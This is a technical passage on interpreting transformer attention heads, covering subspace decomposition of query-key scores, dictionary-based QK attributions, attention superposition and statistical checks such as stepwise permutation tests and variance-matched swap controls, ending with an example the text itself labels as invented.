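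The lexical rank stopped rising once the contrast included enough objects, so it isn't simply the number of objects. Ten dimensions must represent far more than ten nouns. As in the toy heads with superposition, a single direction is therefore unlikely to represent just one object.

The 3,000 prompts gave about 12 samples per feature. The low ranks suggest that sampling noise was small compared with the signal. Noise would spread over all 128 directions, so if it had made up more than 1% of the total squared strength, the 99% rule would have counted many more dimensions. This is evidence for the subspace as a whole, but not for the individual directions within it.

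In swap tests on 1,000 prompts, changing either the order part or the lexical part of the keys moved some of the attention, and changing both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same ranks had almost no effect. Lee and colleagues also ran PCA on the raw queries and keys, without any contrast. Order appeared in the first few components, but PCA didn't show where the lexical information was. PLS also favours high-variance directions, so without a contrast it might well find the order relation but rank the lexical one much lower.

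*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), a study of how models track what characters believe, supports the role of order with a different kind of evidence. It first used interventions to find a subspace that carries the order of the correct answer, then projected each head's query weights onto it and measured the size of the result. Heads in later layers aligned with this subspace, which fits the paper's account that a query carries a "pointer" and attends to the token with the matching "address". This alignment tests only the query side, so a head that reads the pointer could still compare it with something other than the address.

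### Dividing a score among subspaces

Once a researcher has a subspace for order and another for object identity, they can ask how much each contributes to a particular attention score. Lee and colleagues split the query into three parts. They project it onto the order subspace, subtract the result, project what remains onto the lexical subspace, and treat the rest as unexplained:

q_order = P_order q

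q_lex = P_lex(q − q_order)

q_rest = q − q_order − q_lex

The dot product of each part with a key gives that part's share of the score, and the shares add up exactly. (As usual, the model divides them all by the square root of the head's length.)

If the two subspaces overlap, the overlap counts toward the one removed first. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and remove order first because it has fewer dimensions. The effect can be large, as in a two-dimensional head with an order direction of (1, 0), a lexical direction of (0.6, 0.8), a query of (2, 1) and a key of (1, 1). The score is 3, which divides as follows:

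| Removed first | Order | Lexical | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 2.00 | 1.12 | −0.12 |
| Lexical | 0.80 | 2.80 | −0.60 |

Order is the main reason for the score in one calculation and a minor one in the other. The two directions together span the whole plane and should explain everything, so the unexplained part here is also an artefact. It arises because the second projection doesn't adjust for the overlap with the first. Projecting the query onto both subspaces jointly would remove this artefact, and reporting the overlap as its own share would avoid crediting it to either subspace. The problem may be small in a head with 128 dimensions, where only about 8% of the squared length of a direction in a 3-dimensional subspace lies in an unrelated 10-dimensional one.

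The division also uses only the query's subspaces and multiplies each part of the query by the whole key. The share assigned to "order" therefore includes anything in the key that happens to line up with the order part of the query. Because Llama and Qwen use rotary embeddings, rescaling one rotary plane of the queries and applying the inverse scaling to the same plane of the keys leaves every score unchanged but can change these shares.

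Lee and colleagues illustrate the method with a single prompt, in which part of each score stays unexplained, and give no average over prompts. The head relies more on the lexical subspace here, though they note that this may be because that subspace has more dimensions. Dividing the score between subspaces also shows errors that the softmax would hide, such as a wrong box that scores well in the order subspace. For an overall figure, it would make sense to subtract the average over all keys first, because an unexplained component shared by every key doesn't affect attention, even if it is large.

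### Starting from a dictionary of features

Contrastive covariance requires a researcher to know what to look for, while CCA and PLS return unlabeled directions. A third approach starts from features that another network, a *sparse autoencoder*, has already learned. The autoencoder rewrites each token vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary, plus a constant bias and an error. Researchers can label each feature in advance from the text that activates it.

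Kamath and colleagues used such a dictionary to decompose Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention scores, as described earlier. They call the results *QK attributions*. A query feature fᵢ of strength aᵢ and a key feature fⱼ of strength cⱼ add aᵢcⱼ fᵢ'Ωfⱼ to the score, and the remaining terms involve the bias or an error. Sorting the terms by size gives a list of candidate reasons for the score.

This method has three advantages over a correlation method. The features needn't be perpendicular or uncorrelated, so "dog" and "wolf" can overlap and still have separate entries. The calculation works on a single prompt, because there is no covariance to estimate. It also keeps the part of the attention score that is the same for every query, which CCA and PLS lose when they centre the queries. For instance, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, some of its heads attend to the option that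 carries a "correct answer" feature. Part of this attention comes from the query's constant bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and do so more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer.

The sign of each term also helps show what a head searches for. Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow. In one group of heads, a "yellow" feature in the query and "banana" features in the key raised the score. In another group, the same features lowered it, while "red" and "banana" raised it. The first group attends when two properties agree and the second when they conflict. When the researchers weakened "yellow" and added "red" on the query side of these heads, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. CCA flips one direction in any negatively correlated pair to make the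 correlation positive, so a researcher who labels only the positive end of each direction could miss that a head looks for a mismatch.

QK attributions depend on the quality of the dictionary. Anything it fails to represent goes into the error terms, which have no labels. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace where the "correct answer" feature came from because error terms obscured the earlier steps. The method also explains only one token's score at a time. Attributions for the competing tokens are available, but so far a person has to look through them to find out why those tokens scored lower.

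A dictionary with 10,000 features on each side would produce 100 million terms, one for each pair of features. Almost all of them would contribute a little, because unrelated features overlap by chance in a head's short query and key vectors. One remedy, which Kamath and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work, is to train a *mask* along with the dictionary. The mask multiplies each pair's contribution, and a penalty pushes as many of its entries as possible to zero.

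The mask then selects which pairs to keep, whereas CCA and PLS select them by correlation or covariance. This is useful if the mask is trained to select pairs by the attention they produce. Lowering a token's score from −5 to −9 when another token scores 8 barely changes attention, but it can add a lot of variance to the queries and keys. However, when two features nearly always occur together, the mask can keep either one and reproduce attention equally well, so the choice of pair is partly arbitrary, like a CCA weight when two variables are near copies.

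### Rules that include distracting keys

Unlike QK attributions, which explain one prompt at a time, a direction pair is meant to describe a head in general. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for general rules in GPT-2 Small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head, then tried to use features of the tokens that the head compares to predict when each output feature would be active.

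Their input dictionary had 24,576 features, which allows about 600 million query-key pairs. For each output feature, they took the 100 key features that most promote it when the head copies them. For each key feature, they then took the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, leaving 10,000 candidate pairs. They ranked the candidates either by their weights or by their effect on the output feature in a small set of training examples. In a typical rule, an output feature becomes active when "then" follows an earlier "If".

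About 100 rules of this kind were enough to describe most of the output features well. The fit was worse in later layers, which also needed more rules. The test was fairly lenient because it compared the texts that activated a feature most with random texts in which the feature was inactive. As Friedman and colleagues note, random texts rarely resemble the real examples closely enough to show that a rule is too broad.

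Their most useful result for this question concerns keys that attract attention but suppress the output. One first-layer feature activates at the end of web addresses, when "com" attends to an earlier "://". If the text also contains "twitter", that token draws attention away from "://" and the feature weakens. The "twitter" key has a higher attention score for "com" than the "://" key does (0.097 against 0.079), but copying it slightly lowers the output feature.

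CCA and PLS on attention-weighted pairs would show that "com" attends to both tokens, but not that one of them is a distractor that weakens the output feature. This difference is visible only in the weights that determine what the head copies. By a rough count, more than a quarter of the features in the first layer had such a distractor, and the share grew in higher layers. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a rule also contained the distractor. When Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of the distractor to the start of a text, the output feature became weaker with each copy.

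Some features in GPT-2 Small also depend on how often a word appears. One, for example, grows stronger as "games" is repeated, which a rule about a single pair of tokens can't express. The rules also treat each pair in isolation, although a match between "then" and "If" might count for less when they are far apart. Friedman and colleagues point out that the dictionary may be part of the problem, since its features may not be the best units for describing attention. They suggest training dictionaries on the queries and keys themselves.

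### The same head on ordinary text

Studying a head with prompts about fruit or boxes shows only what it does on those prompts. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining heads across ordinary text and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tool shows which tokens a head attends to, computes QK attributions from a dictionary of 10 million features, and plots the principal components of the queries, keys and outputs.

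One early head was already known to measure the length of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" in front of them, since the model splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776". The queries, keys and outputs for these three unrelated behaviours formed separate clusters.

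CCA would describe this head poorly. Three matched clusters of queries and keys produce at most two strong direction pairs, because the differences between three averages span only two dimensions. Each pair would contrast some of the behaviours with the others rather than represent a single behaviour. Separating the clusters first would have limited benefit, because the attended token in the cluster for years is always "1", so the keys hardly vary and there is little for CCA to correlate. The feature dictionary handles this case easily, with a "1" feature in the key and a feature for the three digits in the query. But the attributions didn't reveal that the head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, which Luger and colleagues found by changing the year in a fixed prompt.

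On ordinary text, the attention of the head that picks answers to multiple-choice questions depends on quite different features in those questions, sentiment classification and dialogue. The key-side features for "correct answer" and for other kinds of relevant content are almost perpendicular in the token vectors, but they point in similar directions after the head's key weights have transformed them. CCA works on these transformed vectors, so it might find one general pair where the dictionary has many specific ones. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single general behaviour, but they checked only a few examples and don't have a description precise enough to test.

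A third head attends to the item that doesn't belong in a list. In 98% of 185 sentences of the form "(five cities) are all cities in (country)", each with one foreign city, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. After subtracting averages, a country's query had a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. The token vectors of a country and its own cities had a cosine of 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign.

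On real text this behaviour was much harder to recognize. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a", and replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. A label based on the most strongly attended tokens would have been useless, whatever method had produced the direction. Luger and colleagues also warn that PCA can separate behaviours along high-variance directions that don't affect attention scores. PLS has the same risk.

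### Can a few direction pairs reproduce attention?

Any head's score is exactly a sum over direction pairs, since an SVD of Ω gives at most 64 or 128 of them. The harder requirement is that only a few pairs should matter for any given query and key. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this idea with a method called *QK diagonalization*. They trained paired query and key features, and allowed each query feature to interact only with its partner. The sum of these interactions, after a softmax, had to reproduce the attention of a real head.

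In the simplest version, each feature was a single direction, so the model was a list of direction pairs. Jermyn and colleagues couldn't find a setup that matched the original attention closely while using far fewer active pairs than the head has dimensions. Roughly 1,000 pairs accounted for nearly all of the model's performance, and adding more didn't improve it. Those pairs concerned *induction*, in which a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and attends to what came next. Many were easy to interpret, such as one for surnames and another for syllables that begin with C or K.

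The results were preliminary, and Jermyn and colleagues couldn't rule out a problem with the training. But they suspected that pairs of single directions are too limited, and moved on to features with several dimensions on each side. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They trained replacements for whole attention layers in Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, and performance fell considerably when the new heads' queries and keys had fewer dimensions than the originals.

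Luger and colleagues suggest that many units of attention may need only two to six dimensions, but that others may need almost as many as a full head. The order subspaces found by Lee and colleagues would fall within the two-to-six range, and their lexical subspaces lie somewhat above it. If this is typical, the useful result of CCA or PLS will often be a matched pair of subspaces, and a researcher who tries to name each direction separately will be splitting up dimensions that the head uses together.

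### One search spread over several heads

The analysis so far has treated one head at a time, but a layer might spread one search over several heads, just as it can spread a feature over several neurons. Researchers call this *attention superposition*. If it is common, CCA on one head would return parts of several searches.

Jermyn and colleagues looked for attention superposition with a model whose learned features could each use their own mixture of the attention patterns of a layer's heads. They trained 100,000 such features on an 18-layer transformer. When they restricted each feature to one head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also looked worse, and more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues considered this moderate evidence for attention superposition. Another possible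 explanation is that a mixture of patterns is more flexible than a single one. For example, some of the unrestricted features subtracted attention to the previous token, which no single softmax head can do.

Replacement layers allow a more direct count. Each has hundreds of times as many heads as the original layer, and each new head writes along only one direction. For Pythia-160M, He and colleagues, who built these layers, estimated how much of each new head's output came from each original head, and counted how many original heads were needed to account for more than 90% of it.

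| Original heads needed | Share of new heads |
|---|---|
| One | about half |
| Two | about a quarter |
| Three | about an eighth |
| More than three | about an eighth |

These figures come from the paper's detailed analysis. Its main text gives a lower estimate, with about 25% of the new heads spread over several original ones.

Either figure shows that heads share outputs, which is not quite the same as sharing a search. One of the new heads performs induction for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally from two original heads. But both of these perform induction on their own, so they look more like duplicates than like two parts of one search. When He and colleagues made the new heads keep the original query and key weights, the share of unexplained variance rose only from about 11.2% to 12.4%, which also suggests that the original searches are nearly adequate.

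Layers may share features too. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the vectors that heads copy in layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They chose these layers because both contain clear induction heads, so duplication could also explain part of this saving.

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they still suspected attention superposition but had no confirmed example in a real language model. A convincing example would be a behaviour that makes no sense in any single head but does when several heads are viewed together. The heads that measure line length don't qualify, because each can be understood on its own.

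To look for such an example with CCA, a researcher could join the queries of all the heads in a layer into one view and their keys into another. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads of 64 dimensions per layer, each view would have 768 variables, so 50 samples per feature across both views would require 76,800 independent observations. Collecting that many is feasible, but choosing the token pairs becomes harder. Each head has its own softmax and may attend to a different token, so the researcher would have to decide which head's attention determines the key paired with each query.

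## How a proposed pairing can be tested

A direction pair may come from chance, from the topics of the texts, from the head's arbitrary coordinates, or from something the head uses to direct its attention. Each possibility requires a different check.

### Choices to fix in advance

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this example to argue that interpretability needs the same safeguards as other statistical work. It also cites a neuroscience study in which research groups given the same data and question reached different results.

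A researcher who studies a head has similar freedom, because each choice of token-pair rule, corpus and ridge penalty gives somewhat different pairs. Trying several and reporting only the clearest result makes it more likely that the reported correlation is due to chance. To guard against this, the researcher can explore on some documents, write down the rule and settings, and then run the analysis once on other documents.

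Every step that learns from the data, including PCA, whitening and the choice of heads, should use only the fitting documents. Running PCA on all the documents is a smaller risk because PCA doesn't use the pairing between queries and keys. Selecting variables by their correlation with the other view is much riskier. Dinga and colleagues therefore reselected their 150 brain connections in each of ten test rounds, using only the participants in the fitting set. Such care may affect whether a study finds a relation. In a review by Vieira and colleagues, three of the four brain-connectivity studies of mixed diagnoses found no significant relation, and those three were among the most rigorous in testing on held-out people.

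If the researcher also uses the held-out documents to choose a ridge penalty, the best score will be slightly too high, because it is partly due to luck. In *nested validation*, the researcher avoids this by choosing the penalty using splits within the fitting documents, then measuring the correlation on documents that weren't used to choose it.

### Permutation tests for successive pairs

A permutation test keeps the queries in place, shuffles the keys among them, and repeats the whole analysis. The p-value is the share of runs, counting the original, in which the correlation is at least as high as in the real data. With B shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/(B + 1), so 20 shuffles are the fewest that can give a value below 0.05.

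This simple permutation test works only for the first pair, as Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020) show in *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis*. Suppose a head has ten real pairs. Its eleventh correlation is then the largest one produced by chance, but the test compares it with the eleventh largest chance correlation in the shuffled data, which is smaller. The eleventh pair would therefore almost certainly look significant even though it is noise.

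Winkler and colleagues test the pairs in order. They run CCA once and replace both views with their projections. To test pair k, they drop the first k − 1 projections on each side, shuffle what is left, and run CCA again. The reported p-value is the largest one so far, so a weaker pair can never look more significant than a stronger one. In simulations with 100 observations and no real relation, the simple method without correction found at least one false pair in 18% of datasets, while the stepwise method did so in 4.7%, close to the intended 5%. When the views differ in size, the test must keep the larger view's leftover dimensions, because leaving them out raised the error rate to 91%.

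The choice of test statistic affects which relations the test can detect. When the real relation was spread over several pairs, a statistic that combines all the remaining correlations detected the first pair 83% of the time, compared with 37% for a statistic based on the largest correlation alone. When there was only one real pair, the largest-correlation statistic detected it 58% of the time, compared with 42% for the combined statistic. A head that compares many properties is closer to the case with several pairs.

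Removing a nuisance variable, such as token position, can also invalidate the test. Regressing the same variables out of both views makes the observations depend on one another, and an ordinary shuffle breaks that dependence. In a simulation with 100 observations and 15 nuisance variables, the error rate was 84%. In a similar simulation with 1,000 observations, it was about 8%, so the problem should be small for thousands of documents and a few nuisance variables. Winkler and colleagues correct the problem by converting the residuals to a smaller set of exchangeable observations before shuffling.

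Tokens from the same document depend on one another, so the shuffle has to preserve that dependence. Two kinds of shuffle do this, and they test different hypotheses. The first exchanges whole blocks of keys between documents of equal length. This keeps the dependence within each view but breaks every link between the views, including a shared topic, so the "food goes with food" pair would pass. The second shuffles the attended keys among queries of the same document, never giving a query a later token. This keeps the shared topic, so a pair that passes reflects something beyond the document's subject.

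If a researcher picks the strongest pair from 1,000 heads, they should repeat that selection in each shuffle, as in the depression study. The p-value is then based on comparing the chosen pair with the highest correlation in each shuffled run. Gröger and colleagues do the equivalent when they compare networks by their best-matching layers. Correcting each head's p-value separately would require about 20,000 shuffles to reach the threshold of 0.00005.

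### Why a significant pair can have unstable directions

A permutation test can show that a correlation is larger than chance would produce, but not that the estimated directions are close to the true ones. Estimating the directions accurately takes more data than detecting the correlation. Suppose that two views of 128 variables each share one true correlation of 0.2, and we have 10,000 independent observations. Sampling theory predicts that CCA will estimate the correlation at about 0.26, clearly above the largest correlation expected by chance, 0.22. But each estimated direction will be about 34° from the true one, and a second sample of the same size would give a direction about 47° from the first. Helmer and colleagues' Human Connectome results also combined a correlation above chance with unstable directions.

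A measure of stability should cover the whole direction. Vieira and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity between entire weight vectors, although several of the studies they reviewed gave a separate confidence interval for each weight. Comparing entire vectors is essential for queries, because the individual coordinates of a query don't correspond to named variables.

Pairs of similar strength can rotate into one another, so the two samples should be compared by the subspaces these pairs span. *Principal angles* measure how close two subspaces are. Let the columns of U and V be perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. The singular values of U'V are the cosines of the principal angles, and these cosines all equal 1 if the subspaces are the same. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of 10/128, or about 0.08. Both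 samples should use the same fixed whitening, so that the comparison doesn't depend on the head's coordinates.

We can repeat this comparison across random halves of the documents, across corpora and across ridge penalties. Disagreement between halves suggests that there is too little data. If the halves agree when both come from novels or both come from computer code, but results differ between novels and code, the head may behave differently on each. If a pair ranks first only at some penalties, its rank depends on how the researcher chose to weight variance. For PLS, agreement between halves isn't enough to support a pair, because PLS can find the same directions in both halves just because they vary most.

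### Controls built from the model

Researchers can compare a trained neural network with a copy that has learned nothing, a control that isn't available for brains. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model label the features, then measured how well each label predicted where its feature was active. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but there was a gap in the smallest.

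The likely reason is that a random network still preserves which word is which. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell to near chance. Features in the random copies also tended to respond to only one or a few specific tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A label such as "the word *dog*" is therefore weak evidence that a head has learned anything.

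For a head, the simplest version of this control replaces W_Q and W_K with random matrices of the same size and scale and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The random head's attention still follows its own QK matrix, so CCA can find real and repeatable pairs in it. Finding pairs therefore proves nothing by itself, and the two heads should be compared on how strong their pairs are and how well the pairs' labels work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other controls, including random rotations, partly trained checkpoints and models in which a single block has random weights. Partly trained checkpoints can show when in training a pair appeared.

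A proposed pair can also be compared with the head's own weights. In the Gaussian model, CCA should recover the singular vectors of Ω after scaling by the square root of each view's covariance. If a CCA pair resembles none of the leading singular vectors, it may describe the text, or the Gaussian assumptions may fail for this head. Another test is to apply a random change of basis that leaves every attention score the same and rerun the analysis. Plain CCA should return the same projections, so any change means that the code has an error or that a ridge penalty or PCA step depends on arbitrary coordinates. For a head with rotary embeddings, the change of basis can only rotate and rescale each rotary plane.

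### Swapping keys against a fair control

A researcher can next test whether the pair matters to attention by swapping one component between two tokens' keys, as Lee and colleagues did, and measuring how much attention shifts. Because the attention score is linear in the key, the researcher can calculate the shift from stored queries and keys, and needs to run the model again only to measure the effect on its output. That effect can be small even if the pair is real. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in their review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, that when two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little but removing both changes a great deal.

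A CCA key direction b is a direction for measuring keys, and moving a key along b also changes its projections onto the other key directions. The following swap changes only one projection:

k_new = k + Syy b (b'k_other − b'k)

Here b is scaled so that b'Syy b = 1. CCA makes the other projections uncorrelated with this one, so the swap doesn't change them. The result is also the same in every basis. But the swap moves the key along everything that varies with the projection, so an effect attributed to b may come from a correlated property. Moving the key along b itself avoids this problem, but the result depends on the basis, so both methods are worth trying.

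Random directions are a weak control, as in the category experiment. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) notes that swapping two inputs' values along a direction does nothing if the values are nearly the same, so a fair control needs as much variance as the direction under test. No study of attention heads seems to have matched its controls for variance, but doing so is simple.

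Suppose the tested direction has a variance of 6. We choose one random direction from the strongest principal components of the keys, with a variance of 10, and another from the weakest, with a variance of 0.5. The two are uncorrelated, so 0.76 times the first plus 0.65 times the second has a variance of 0.58 × 10 + 0.42 × 0.5, or about 6. Repeating this with other random choices gives a set of controls that move keys as far as the real swap does. If the tested direction has more variance than any other, no match exists. We could then move the keys further along the random directions, but this may produce keys that never occur in real text.

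### The dispute over dormant pathways

A dispute about subspace interventions centres on unnatural activations. Makelov and colleagues argue that such an intervention can change a model's behaviour through a direction the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and combines them with weights (0, 2, 1), so its output is x. Similarly, a key of (x, 0, x) and a query of (0, 2, 1) give a score of x.

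Only the third value carries the signal. The first varies but has no effect, so it is *disconnected*. The second would have an effect but is always zero, so it is *dormant*. If we take the hidden values for x = 1 and replace their component along the direction halfway between the first two values with the component from x = 5, they become (3, 2, 1). The variation in the disconnected value has activated the dormant one, so the output becomes 5, as if we had swapped the third value.

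Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. They used an optimization method, distributed alignment search, to find a direction in a feed-forward layer that controls which name the model predicts. Swapping along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping the entire layer's activations slightly increased that preference. After they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction was only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with a reduction of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

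In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that real activations usually vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction can have an ignored part. In the toy network, they apply the test to the third hidden value, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the ignored part cuts the output of the swap from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

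That calculation uses the remaining part of the direction without rescaling it to length one. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a swap along the subspace this part spans, which requires a vector of length one. With that vector, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5, because this network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

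The reply is stronger on the experiments. The direction in the feed-forward layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the prediction by itself, since three components with this much influence would change it together. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other facts, and that the method needs many examples for fitting and separate ones for testing. Both sides' results suggest that the feed-forward layer carries little information about the names' positions, so they disagree mainly about how to interpret a partial effect.

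This problem is less likely with a head's keys. The feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden values and an output of 768, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on the output, whereas queries can vary along all 128 dimensions of a key. CCA and PLS also choose directions by correlation or covariance, not by their effect on the output, so they don't search for dormant pathways. But a direction that queries hardly use could still be part of a pair. If a swap along a single direction moves more attention than a swap of the whole key, that would be one warning sign.

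### Labels that predict attention

Heap and colleagues describe two tests of labels for single features. In *detection*, a language model receives the label and picks out the passages where the feature is active on at least one token. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the language model judges whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature is active.

A label for a direction pair has to predict a relation between tokens. A researcher could write the label "pronoun seeks animal" from one set of documents and then find pronouns in another set. For each pronoun, a judge uses only the label to choose between two earlier tokens, and the label succeeds if the head gave the chosen token more attention. Guessing would be right half the time, but labels from other pairs and from a random head are better baselines.

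The test tokens should cover the full range of projections. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that feature labels scored significantly lower on randomly chosen text than on a mixture that included the most active examples. The wrong options should also be plausible. If the choice in every sentence is between an animal and a comma, "pronoun seeks noun" will predict the head's choice as well as "pronoun seeks animal". Sentences that contain both a dog and a bone can be used to distinguish the two labels.

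### An invented example

Suppose a researcher has a head with 128 dimensions and 3,000 prompts from unrelated documents. The researcher decides in advance to take one query from each prompt and one key drawn according to the head's attention, excluding the attention sink. The researcher then fits CCA on 2,000 prompts and keeps the other 1,000 for testing. Because the prompts are independent, the stepwise test can use an ordinary shuffle. Three canonical pairs pass, but the fourth, with a correlation of 0.49, is no stronger than chance.

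The head is invented. For each pair, the first two correlations and the cosine between halves come from sampling theory, assuming true correlations of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.40. The other numbers are made up to show how the checks can disagree.

| Check | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the 2,000 fitting prompts | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Stepwise p-value with 999 shuffles | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
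| Correlation in the 1,000 test prompts | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Same, with a random key from the prompt | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Cosine between directions from two halves | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Cosine with the closest singular vector of the scaled weights | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Attention moved by a key swap | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Attention moved by variance-matched swaps | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
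| Correct predictions from the label | 51% | 78% | 56% |

Pair 1 is the strongest, and it is stable and significant. But its correlation hardly changes when a random key from the same prompt replaces the one the head attended to, so the pair describes the topics of the prompts. Its match with the weights is about what chance would give for the closest of 128 directions.

Pair 2 passes every check, so a researcher could reasonably report it as something this head looks for on this kind of text, while noting that the label fails in 22% of cases.

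Pair 3 is harder to judge. It is significant and holds up on the test prompts, but two halves of the fitting data give almost unrelated directions. Its resemblance to the weights suggests that the relation is real but the directions are poorly estimated, with an expected error of 38°. An error that large would explain the small effect of the swap and the weak label. About 6,000 fitting prompts would bring the error below 20°. Until then, the singular vector from the weights is probably the better guide to what the pair means.
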